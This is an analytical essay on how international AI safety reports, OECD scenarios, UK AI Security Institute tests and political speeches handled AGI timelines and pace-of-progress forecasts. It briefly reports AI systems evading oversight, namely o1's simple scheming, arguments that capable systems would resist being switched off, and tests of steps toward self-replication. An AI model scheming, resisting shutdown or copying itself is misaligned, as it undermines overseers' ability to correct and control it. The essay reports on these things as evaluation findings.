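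The International AI Safety Report comes closest to a timeline estimate on the first question. According to the report, if progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out AI gaining the necessary capabilities within "the next several years". If progress was slower, AI was unlikely to gain them in that time. The chance of AI gaining them within several years is therefore roughly limited by the chance of extremely rapid progress. But the report doesn't estimate that chance or say how many years "several" means, so this is not quite a usable forecast.

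The International AI Safety Report listed ten relevant capabilities, including deception, cyberattacks and developing other AI systems. Researchers who tested o1 before its release found that it could do a simple form of *scheming*, which means pursuing a goal by evading human oversight. The report described this as a modest advance, and experts agreed that existing systems could not undermine human control.

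It was harder to judge whether an AI system would use such abilities. Some mathematical models suggest that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But some of these models assume that all the ways a system might generalise from its training are equally likely, which doesn't match how developers train real systems. Someone could therefore expect very capable AI soon and still think loss of control unlikely.

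The wider group of emerging risks includes hacking, large-scale job losses and loss of control. According to the key findings, some experts expected serious harm from these risks within a few years, and others thought it was decades away. The key findings don't include the number of experts who held each view.

Neither the executive summary nor the sections on future capabilities and loss of control quote a survey or forecast of when AGI will arrive. The closest they come is a remark, much like the interim report's, that some researchers now expected highly capable AI sooner, again with three references and no figures. This is strange, because elsewhere the report recommends forecasting as a way to inform important decisions about AI, while noting its shortcomings. It also puts the future pace of progress first in a list of questions that researchers agreed it would help to know more about.

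### What changed since May 2024

The three speeds appear in both reports, but some of the wording around them changed.

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace, in the opening summary | Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely"; others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely" | Progress "could be anything from slow to extremely rapid" |
| Support for the three speeds | "Experts variously support the possibility" | "Both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories" |
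| Loss of control, for experts between the extremes | A "low-likelihood" risk | A "modest-likelihood" risk |

The change in the first row removed information. The old sentence was vague, but ministers could learn from it that some experts firmly expected a slowdown. The new sentence gives only the range. The executive summary of the International AI Safety Report still includes the line about experts variously supporting the three speeds, so the change in the second row is an addition, though not a very meaningful one for the reasons above.

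The most important change is in the third row, where "low" became "modest", which sounds higher. The executive summary also added a time limit by describing opinion on loss of control "within the next several years". A modest chance within several years is a considerably stronger claim than a low chance at some unspecified time. The growth in AI's abilities during 2024 might justify the stronger claim, but the section cites no new survey showing that the experts in question had changed their minds. Neither word has a number attached, so readers can't tell how large the change was meant to be.

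Bengio's team also dropped a sentence from the interim report's summary of loss of control. It had explained that the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control or judging when the relevant capabilities might arrive. The full report says instead that research is "gradually advancing these debates". The new wording is more hopeful, but it omits the best explanation of why the report gives no date for those capabilities.

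The interim report had already said that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. The full report adds that uncertainty can make people fatalistic, and that "AI does not happen to us". These additions look like a response to Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about the interim report's bleak tone. The full report's contents page no longer lists a section for differing views.

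## The Key Updates of late 2025 and the 2026 report

Bengio's team began issuing Key Updates because a yearly report couldn't keep pace with AI. The first, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October 2025.

Bengio and the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, gave their reasons at more length in an article for the news site Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025). Reasoning models were new in January, and it was unclear how much they mattered. By October millions of people used them every day. They argued that people get used to each advance so quickly that they misjudge the pace. They also pointed out that the recent gains had come largely without bigger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers had more good techniques to find and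 that AI was more likely to keep improving than to plateau, a prediction the First Key Update does not make.

### Results up to October 2025

Reasoning models, such as o1, use chains of thought. Developers train them with *reinforcement learning*, which here means giving the model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for solving them. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and most of the progress was in those fields.

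| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Inconsistent | Gold-medal standard, with five of six problems solved (July) |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | Almost 0% in early 2024; about 40% in late 2024 | Over 60% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | Under 5% | About 26% (August) |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | About 10% in early 2025 | About 25% |
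| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | About 75% in December 2024 | About 85% |

The last two rows come from the Transformer article. For Humanity's Last Exam, the First Key Update attributes the score of under 5% to models from early 2024, while the article gives about 5% for the start of 2025. The article's later starting date makes the improvement look much faster.

Bengio and colleagues gave good reasons not to treat these scores as a measure of useful work. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found that models' answers overlapped word for word with the benchmark by up to 35%, compared with 18% for similar tasks elsewhere, which suggests the models had memorised some of it. On a coding test designed to avoid this problem, the best reasoning model solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones. AI agents also did badly at ordinary office work. The best completed fewer than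 40% of tasks in a realistic simulation of customer service, 30% of 175 tasks at a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip.

The November supplement on safeguards and risk management, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), added nothing on timelines.

### How long a task can AI finish?

For anyone interested in timelines, the most useful figure in the First Key Update is the time horizon. The 2026 report takes its figures from a 2025 study by Kwa and colleagues, who measured the horizon roughly as follows:

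1. They assembled 170 software and research tasks, from bug fixes that take minutes to new features that take days.
2. They estimated how long each task takes a skilled person.
3. They had AI models attempt the tasks. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer.
4. For each model, they found the task length at which it succeeds half the time. They did the same for an 80% success rate.

In August 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of just under half an hour. Success rates fall quickly on tasks longer than the horizon. Models that complete half of the tasks lasting 2.5 hours complete fewer than a quarter of those lasting four hours.

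Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. With a *doubling time* of d months, a horizon of L grows to L × 2^(t/d) after t months. At the seven-month rate, an 80% horizon of 30 minutes in August 2025 would reach an eight-hour working day after four doublings, or 28 months, at the end of 2027. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) projected that, if this trend continued, AI would complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030.

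Progress may already have been faster than the seven-month doubling trend. The First Key Update reports that the 50% horizon rose nearly sevenfold within a year, which implies a doubling roughly every four months. The Transformer article implies a similar rate, with the horizon rising from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. However, the 80% horizon rose from under ten minutes to about half an hour in a year, which is closer to that trend.

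The six-year average was a reasonable choice, because one year is a short period for estimating a growth rate. But section 1.3 of the 2026 report, on capabilities by 2030, doesn't mention the faster rate, which would make a large difference to the forecast. At the 50% level, a working month of 160 hours was about six doublings away in August 2025. AI would reach that length in early 2029 if each doubling took seven months, and in late 2027 if each took four.

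#### Why this is not a date for AGI

Extrapolating the trend gives a date when AI would complete tasks of a given length and kind at a given success rate. Nobody knows what time horizon AGI would need, and even 80% reliability is too low for many professional jobs.

The horizon also varies widely between kinds of work. A paper for the OECD, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), lists figures from METR for seven kinds. The last column of the table extends each trend from August 2025 until the horizon reaches a working month.

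| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon reaches 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 2026 |
| Mathematics questions | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 2027 |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2029 |
| Using a computer | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 2029 |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 2030 |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 2031 |
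| Driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 2036 |

The same method gives dates ten years apart. Driving and robotics may not matter for AGI, since the official definitions cover only cognitive tasks. But computer use surely does, and in 2025 AI could manage less than two minutes of it. The measure also stops making sense for some kinds of task, since nobody writes multiple-choice science questions that take a month to answer.

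### Four scenarios from the OECD

In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio promised "more specific scenarios and forecasts" to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes. The scenarios come from the OECD paper.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 | 4 hours |
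| Progress slows | A useful assistant for work on a computer, but poor at learning new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s | 48 hours |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does many digital tasks lasting a month | Moore's law | 576 hours |
| Progress accelerates | A human-level remote worker that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 | Over 730 hours |

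These scenarios are much better than the earlier reports' "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" because a minister can now see what each outcome would look like and what might cause it. The fourth scenario would meet the earlier reports' definition of AGI, although the term does not appear in section 1.3.

The last column appears only in the OECD paper, which gives the middle two figures as 2 days and 24 days. Hobbs and colleagues used calendar time, with 24 hours in a day and 43,830 minutes in a month. Their 24 days are therefore 576 hours, or 72 eight-hour working days. Their extrapolation implies that AI in the third scenario would complete software projects that take a person more than three months.

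#### Dates in an annex

To get these figures, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the doubling time would stay the same if progress continued, increase by 30% with each doubling if progress slowed, and decrease by 10% with each doubling if it accelerated. If progress stalled, the horizon would double once more and then stop growing.

They called the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and gave dates for other values. The fourth scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 with no acceleration. These are the nearest thing to AGI dates in the work behind the 2026 report, but they are very weak evidence.

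The 2027 date follows from the formula, in which successive doublings take 7, 4.9 and 3.4 months and so on. Even infinitely many of them add up to only 7 / 0.3, or about 23 months, so the task length becomes infinite in the summer of 2027. The 2037 date has a different problem. About 20 doublings of seven months each would take the 80% horizon from 26 minutes to more than two centuries of full-time work, but Hobbs and colleagues thought the measure broke down beyond a month. Bengio's team sensibly left these dates out of section 1.3.

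#### The nine experts

The OECD team also reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and had a larger expert group review the scenarios. The nine included Bengio, six senior advisers to the 2026 report, and someone from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helps run the report's secretariat. The ninth, the Osaka roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, had no obvious connection with the report. The 2026 report's writers also gave the OECD team input. The scenarios are therefore partly the views of the report's contributors, and a reader shouldn't count them as independent support for it.

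Hobbs and colleagues asked the nine interviewees when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. This is close to asking when AGI will arrive, but the paper includes no dates from the answers. Some thought AI might surpass human abilities by 2030, and others doubted it would do so even within decades.

Like GO-Science, the OECD team declined to give its scenarios probabilities. But it reported that experts expected performance in 2030 to match the two middle scenarios, although some considered the extremes plausible. Section 1.3 leaves this out and says there is "little expert consensus" on which path is most likely. Nine experts are too few to establish a consensus, but policymakers would have learned more from their expectations than from that sentence.

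### Forecasts with percentages

Most of the expert forecasts in section 1.3 come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys experts and skilled forecasters. They appear to be from a project described by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, in which the institute repeatedly surveys the same panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that the average in an ordinary series of surveys may move because different people replied, whereas a fixed panel shows whether individuals have changed their minds, and may eventually show whose revisions were best.

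The 2026 report uses three of the institute's forecasts:

- Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030.
- In the median forecast, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.
- Experts expected the use of self-driving vehicles still to be limited in 2030.

These forecasts are specific enough to check, but none of them has much bearing on which of the four scenarios will happen.

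In a fourth forecast, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among *superforecasters*, generalists with a strong record of prediction. The figure rose to 18%, presumably for the superforecasters, if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The earlier reports had described very fast progress as possible but had not given a probability for it.

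However, the figures seem to come from a small pilot survey of eight specialists and ten superforecasters, which METR (2025) ran with the institute. With only eight specialists, one person's change of mind can noticeably move the group's median. Section 1.3 describes the survey as a pilot study but doesn't give the sample sizes.

#### Projections that don't add up

The 2026 report estimates that training compute is growing about 5x a year, up from 4x in the previous edition. The body of section 1.3 projects that models would be trained with about 3,000 times today's compute by 2030, but the summary box at the start of the section gives 125 times. The section doesn't explain the difference. The two figures probably count from different dates or cover different periods, since five years of 5x growth gives 3,125 and three years gives 125.

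The figures for algorithmic efficiency have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues estimated that efficiency was improving 2x to 6x a year, and wrote that at the top of this range, developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. But 6x a year for four years is already about 1,300x, and a gain of 10x to 100x is closer to the bottom of the range. The discrepancy matters for rules based on compute thresholds, because faster efficiency gains make a fixed threshold obsolete sooner.

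### Is the disagreement any clearer?

The 2026 report adds numbers to the old way of reporting disagreement but doesn't replace it. It gives policymakers descriptions of four futures, a trend they can extend themselves, and several forecasts with percentages. On the main question of how likely each future is, section 1.3 still uses "some expect" and "others think". The report comes closest to an answer in its introduction, where Bengio's team wrote that most experts expect AI to keep improving. This counts against the stalled scenario, but section 1.3 doesn't use it to rank the four.

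The institute had better numbers on the disagreement, because it had asked its panel about three scenarios of its own for 2030. The technology blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quoted the results. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would eventually judge that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The figure for the slow scenario was 28%, which leaves about half for the middle one.

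These figures are predictions of how many panellists would choose each scenario, and are easy to misread as probabilities. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees almost no chance of most panellists choosing it. Section 1.3 doesn't use the result, perhaps because of the odd wording, and the institute's scenarios don't match the OECD's in any case. With a sentence of explanation, the figures would still have shown that experts leaned towards the middle, as the OECD's interviewees did.

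Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all their questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's uncertainty about their own answer accounted for the other half. The official reports had mostly presented the uncertainty as a dispute between camps, which explains only part of it.

In Section 1.3, Bengio's team wrote that developments since January 2025 had been largely consistent with the "rapid" path in the last report. That is hard to test, since the last report never defined "rapid", but it is some evidence against an early slowdown. It also fits the view Bengio, Clare and Prunkl expressed in October that continued improvement was more likely than a plateau. The report they led four months later described both simply as "plausible". Bengio's note on o3 had similarly gone further than his team's text.

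The institute later asked its panel directly about AGI timelines, in a round of questions that also included the future growth of METR's time horizon. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers that round. It was published in June, four months too late for the 2026 report, but Bengio's team could use it in the next edition.

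## Other official bodies that gave estimates or dates

Bengio's team described the pace of AI as anything from slow to extremely rapid, but other official bodies handled timing differently. The United Nations polled experts about the next 18 months, the OECD ranked future risks largely without asking when they would arrive, and the UK's AI testing institute published measurements. The president of the European Commission gave a specific year in a speech about the budget.

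### The UN's question about the next 18 months

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. The body's job was to recommend how countries should govern AI together. Its members served in a personal capacity, and one of them, Hiroaki Kitano, also sat on Bengio's advisory panel.

The office of the UN's technology envoy polled experts for the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI from 13 to 25 May 2024, and 348 people from 68 countries responded. The office drew up the invitation list from its own contacts and the body's, then kept adding people from regions that discussions of AI often leave out. About half the respondents were nationals of Western countries, and 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

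Two questions were about speed. Respondents compared the next 18 months with the previous three.

| Expected change in pace | Technical change | Adoption and use |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially accelerate | 30% | 34% |
| Accelerate | 44% | 55% |
| Stay the same | 21% | 10% |
| Decelerate | 5% | 0% |

The interim international report came out while the UN poll was open. It said that some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, but not how many. In the UN poll, 5% expected technical change to slow over the 18 months ending in November 2025. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the slowdown described in the report could have come later, but the UN figure at least showed ministers that few of the experts polled expected one soon.

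The answers of the 74% who expected technical change to accelerate are harder to interpret. If the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by more minutes with each doubling, so someone who expected that trend to continue could reasonably have answered "accelerate". Others might have chosen that answer only if they expected the doubling time to shorten. The question also gave the release of new models as an example of technical change, and companies can release models more often without improving them faster. An answer about acceleration implies nothing about AGI, because it doesn't cover how capable AI already is or how far it has to go.

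Respondents who had trained or developed AI were slightly less likely than the rest to expect faster technical change (71% against 76%), but with samples this small, the gap could easily be chance. The makeup of the sample is a bigger concern, because people in the UN's networks may think differently about AI from people outside them. The body called the sample "strong" and "balanced", which is fair for regions and genders. The annex doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate.

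A second UN survey, in August 2024, covered the benefits of AI. The envoy's office invited over 1,000 people and 121 replied, or roughly 12%. This survey did ask by when respondents expected, with 50% confidence, that AI would have a major impact on areas such as economic activity and scientific discovery. The annex on the survey doesn't include the answers to that question.

In the annex, respondents' expectations for the next three years are surprisingly modest. On a scale from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative), they rated AI's contribution to scientific discovery in richer countries at 3.31 so far and 3.25 for the next three years. People who expected rapid progress should have given the next three years a higher rating, unless they took the question to mean only the additional impact. These ratings are hard to reconcile with the May poll, though different people answered that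 poll.

The body's only dated remark about capabilities was that some experts expected companies to deploy AI agents in 2025. The remark referred to an earlier finding that one in six of the respondents who were "very concerned" about unintended harms from AI had mentioned agents. Based on the report's percentages, that is at most about 16 people. The body drew no further conclusions from this limited evidence.

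The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also recommended a permanent scientific panel that would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the UN (2026), and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

### How the OECD ranked risks without dating them

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) lists ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policies. The risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and failures in critical systems. The paper drew on the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, co-chaired by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, IBM's Francesca Rossi and the German official Michael Schönstein. The trade site PPC Land said the group had seventy specialists and described the paper as an outlook to 2040.

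The group had begun with a survey in August 2023. Members rated 131 possible developments and policies from 0 to 10 on two scales, according to a meeting summary by the OECD (2024). *Importance* combined the size of an effect with its probability. *Actionability* was how much like-minded governments could do about it, and the OECD suggested thinking 10 to 20 years ahead for this scale.

Neither scale measures when something will happen. Two members could both give a disastrous AI-assisted cyberattack a 60% chance and an 8 for importance, even if one expects it before 2030 and the other after 2040. Their survey answers would be the same, although the first thinks governments need defences almost immediately and the second would have time for years of research.

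At a meeting in September 2023, some members pointed out that the survey covered impact much more than speed, and that governments can respond better to gradual change than to sudden change of the same size. The OECD replied that it would later do "super forecasting" work focused on time horizons. It had good reason to, since the generative AI advances of late 2022 had surprised many people, as its *Digital Economy Outlook* acknowledged (OECD, 2024).

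Leaving out timing made agreement easier. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can both want clearer liability rules, one of the policies on the OECD's list. A ranking like this also stays useful longer than a list of benchmark scores. But a government that can fund only three of the ten policies this year needs to know which problems will come first, and importance scores are a poor guide to that. The OECD came much closer to addressing timing in its scenarios for 2030, written for the 2026 international report. Hamish Hobbs, who had presented the group's plans for scenarios at the 2023 meeting, was the lead author of the 2030 scenarios.

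### What the AI Security Institute measured

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on a different kind of evidence, the institute's own tests of more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, some before their public release. GO-Science had worried in 2023 that independent experts couldn't examine the newest models, but by 2025 the institute, which is part of the UK government, had staff who could, at least from the outside.

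| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks | Under 9% success (late 2023) | 50% |
| Length of cybersecurity task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below the score of PhD-level experts (2022) | About 60% above it |
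| Simplified versions of steps an AI would need to copy itself onto other computers | Under 5% success (early 2023) | Over 60% |

The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, which were deliberately difficult, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. The models did much better than the experts but still got many answers wrong.

The institute wrote in its executive summary that "performance in some areas" was doubling every eight months. This wording is loose, because a success rate of 50% can double only once. The length of the cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling, and eight months was an upper bound on the doubling time. Going from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour between early 2023 and mid-2025 would mean a doubling about every 11 months. A doubling every eight months would require the first models to have managed only about five minutes, or the later ones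 well over an hour.

The institute didn't project this trend forward, but the calculation used for other time horizons also works here. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 160 hours requires about 7.3 doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, AI would complete half of month-long cybersecurity tasks by spring 2030, or sooner if the true doubling time is shorter.

These results may understate what the models could do. After staff spent two weeks improving a *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and divide a job into steps, the same model scored nearly ten percentage points higher on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the best scaffold, it also needed only about 13% as much text processing to reach a given score. A company or criminal group with more time might improve performance further.

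#### "Plausible" and "in the coming years"

In its introduction, the institute called it "plausible that in the coming years" the trend in its tests might lead to capabilities widely acknowledged as AGI, "or otherwise transformative AI". It defined AGI much as GO-Science had. It also warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

This is a very weak statement about AGI. "Plausible" isn't among the seven terms on the government's probability yardstick, so it has no assigned percentage. "The coming years" could mean three or fifteen, and a system that was only "transformative" would count too. Still, the interim international report had avoided saying even this much in its section on future capabilities. Based on its own tests, a government body with access to the models had now put AGI within the range of outcomes that ministers should take seriously.

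The tests only partly support the sentence. The institute chose them mostly because they matter for national security and public safety, and they don't cover most cognitive work. Models also did much worse on tasks that required success at several stages, and AGI would have to be good at this kind of long, connected work. In a simulated attack on a computer network, models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but rarely the other two. They could find the DNA sequences needed to design a *plasmid*, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

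The institute reported measurements that can be checked, such as a success rate of over 40% on hour-long software tasks. However, outsiders can't check all of them because the institute didn't name the models and kept the details of its most dangerous tests secret. The results also go out of date quickly, and the newest models in the report date from October 2025, two months before publication.

### "Already next year"

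In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), delivered on 20 May, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year", meaning 2026.

She was arguing that the EU, which allocates 90% of its long-term budget in advance, needed more flexibility to respond to unforeseeable events, and she gave AI and natural disasters as examples. Immediately afterwards, she said nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, which seems hard to reconcile with such a confident date.

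Her claim was also weaker than some of the reporting suggested. She said AI would "approach" human reasoning and didn't mention AGI, but MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported her as claiming that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning by the next year. She didn't specify how close AI had to get, so people can still argue about whether she was right, even though the year is nearly over.

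The speech gives no source for 2050 either. That date falls within the range of 2040 to 2068 that GO-Science took from surveys, so it may have come from one of those surveys. If so, von der Leyen was comparing the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance with a prediction of something less demanding, and that change in what was predicted accounts for part of the 24-year shift.

#### Three chief executives

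The Irish Council for Civil Liberties used a freedom of information request to find out what the prediction for 2026 was based on. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually pointed to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. All three had a financial interest in the belief that AI was advancing fast.

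On 10 November 2025 the council published an open letter from 73 scientists asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement and the Commission to evaluate companies' marketing claims and seek impartial scientific evidence. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the letter had more than 200 signatures within a week. Both had signed it, and Birhane had been a member of the UN advisory body. They argued that the speech was not an isolated mistake, because the Commission's AI Continent plan also expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence".

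The scientists were right about the sourcing. The Commission took a date from people who would profit if others believed it and, without naming them, presented it as something "we expect". GO-Science had used similar estimates from laboratory staff in 2023, but it told readers where the estimates came from and warned about the commercial interest.

The objection is weaker as an argument that the date was wrong, because people with a financial interest can still be well informed. The letter, as quoted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), contrasted the executives' statements with "empirical evidence and formal proof". Nobody can formally prove when AI will reach some level of ability, so the surveys would fail that standard too. By then there was also plenty of empirical evidence that AI was improving at reasoning, including the gains in mathematics and programming that Bengio's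 team had reported in October.

In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson said it wasn't predicting human-level AI for the next year. The spokesperson said it meant that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that planning should allow for different scenarios. This was a much better claim than the original, and it was enough to support the argument for a flexible budget. The Commission could have supported it without the three executives, because the International AI Safety Report, which had an EU nominee on its advisory panel, had made much the same point about benchmarks four months before the speech.

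## How governments, legislators and the press used the reports

Speeches, citations, summit texts and news stories show which parts of a report people repeated, including whether they took up the passages on the pace of AI or only those on its risks. They are weaker evidence of what anyone believed after reading it, because a politician can cite a report to support a decision already made, and an official can learn from one without citing it. Interviews with ministers or an experiment would be needed to find out whether reading that progress might be "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" led ministers to expect AGI sooner or later.

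### Sunak's speech and the headlines of October 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, the day after the government published its three papers. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he called the papers a "stark warning" and listed dangers they described, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and, in the most extreme cases, losing control of a superintelligent AI. He gave no date for any of these, saying only that AI was developing at breathtaking speed and that each new wave would be more advanced than the last.

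Sunak conveyed some of the experts' uncertainty about whether the worst would happen, but little of their uncertainty about when. He said that some experts thought humanity would never lose control of AI, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it "right now". That phrase was the closest the speech came to the dates in the GO-Science paper, which ranged from 2025 to never.

Sunak used the uncertainty to support two policies. The UK wouldn't rush to regulate, because, Sunak argued, a government can't write sensible laws for something it doesn't fully understand. It would also set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and propose a global expert panel to publish a report on the state of the science. The first policy depends on timing more than he acknowledged. Waiting for a better understanding does little harm if AGI is forty years away, but it could do a great deal of harm if the laboratory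 staff who told GO-Science "5 to 10 years" were right.

Sunak wanted the panel to take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he described as a body set up to reach an international scientific consensus. The report that eventually came out of his proposal mostly recorded a lack of consensus on the pace of AI.

Press coverage led with the risk of human extinction. The Journal's *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI* (2023) quoted the papers at some length but gave no arrival date for AGI. City AM's *No10* attributed much the same finding to Downing Street, although GO-Science had said its paper wasn't a statement of government policy. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) opened with the risk of extinction, using words Sunak had quoted from a statement by AI experts. The Herald reported that Sunak had warned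 AI could "soon" become superintelligent, but the newspaper had added the word "soon" itself.

GO-Science had made this coverage likely. Journalists on a deadline read summaries, and the executive summary of the UK Government paper included the statement that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat, while all the dates were in paragraph 33. The statement is also much weaker than it sounds in a headline, since it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% or 30%. The Journal and City AM both reported further down in their articles that many experts considered the threat very unlikely, so people who read past the headline got a fairer account.

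The Herald reported one forecast with a deadline, the intelligence-based paper's warning that AI could sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats within two years. A two-year deadline is easier to put in a news story than a range with "never" at one end.

Lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright also read the papers as being about risk. Their *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) placed AGI at one end of a range of dangers, with deepfakes at the other. It said that AGI might threaten human existence, but did not mention that experts disagreed by decades about when AGI might arrive.

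### Twenty-two reactions, none about the dates

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* collected comments from 22 people, mostly academics, for journalists to quote. None of them discussed the estimates of when AGI would arrive. One reason may be that the page linked only to the main discussion paper, which it presented as the work of GO-Science, so some commentators may never have opened the annex with the widest range of dates. But the discussion paper also gave dates, which none of the commentators mentioned.

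The most common complaint was about priorities. Mike Cook of King's College London thought talk of human extinction distracted from harms already happening, and Gina Neff of Cambridge said the summit had left out what most people worried about. Kieran Zucker of Leeds objected to the focus on frontier models, because hospitals and companies were already buying narrower systems with many of the same problems.

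Others had read the same papers as a move away from concern about extinction. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved to find more on near-term harms to society than he had expected, and Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought the government's thinking was shifting towards "more real risks". The space the papers give to each topic fits their reading better than it fits the headlines.

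Several scientists argued against delaying regulation. Anthony Cohn of Leeds accepted that existential risks were "certainly not imminent" but wanted international talks to begin at once, since agreement would take a long time. Nicole Wheeler of Birmingham argued that safeguards had to be in place well before anyone was certain that superintelligence was close. This argument is central to what Bengio's team named the "evidence dilemma" 15 months later.

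Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath came closest to addressing the dispute over pace. The discussion paper had cited research by his group, which attributed language models' apparently sudden abilities to a combination of memory, skill with language and learning from examples in the prompt. He concluded that making models bigger was unlikely to produce reasoning, and that developers could release them without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities.

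The first conclusion was a reasonable position in the debate over scaling, but the second doesn't follow from it. Developers can improve models without making them larger, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer. His comment rested on a claim about model size, so it gave governments little basis for reassurance about AI in general.

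Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London, who declared that she had been a consultant on the GO-Science report, said the papers summarised the literature well. She thought extinction far less likely than disruption to jobs. Like most of the others, she ranked the risks by likelihood and didn't discuss which would come first.

### From three speeds to "experts disagree"

In May 2024 the interim international report got a calmer reception. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* opened with experts' disagreement about what AI could already do and how it might develop. That was accurate, but the article didn't explain what the competing views were, so readers couldn't tell whether the dispute was over a few years or several decades. The reporter had little detail to draw on because the report put no numbers on its three possible speeds of AI progress.

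techUK, the trade association for the UK technology industry, gave more detail in *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*. It said that some experts think a slowdown is most likely, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible. In the interim report's executive summary, the second group considers such progress "possible or likely". By omitting "or likely", techUK left only the first group with a view about what will probably happen. techUK also presented this as a disagreement among the 30 nominated experts, but the report was describing researchers in general.

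techUK then drew a lesson for its members. The report's material on scaling laws and growing compute, it wrote, "underscores the importance of continued investment" in computing infrastructure and research into algorithms. Bengio's team had made no recommendations. It had described what developers were doing and how long they could keep doing it, and someone worried about the speed of AI could use the same figures to argue for slowing down. This is one of the few cases where a reader used the passages on pace for a practical purpose.

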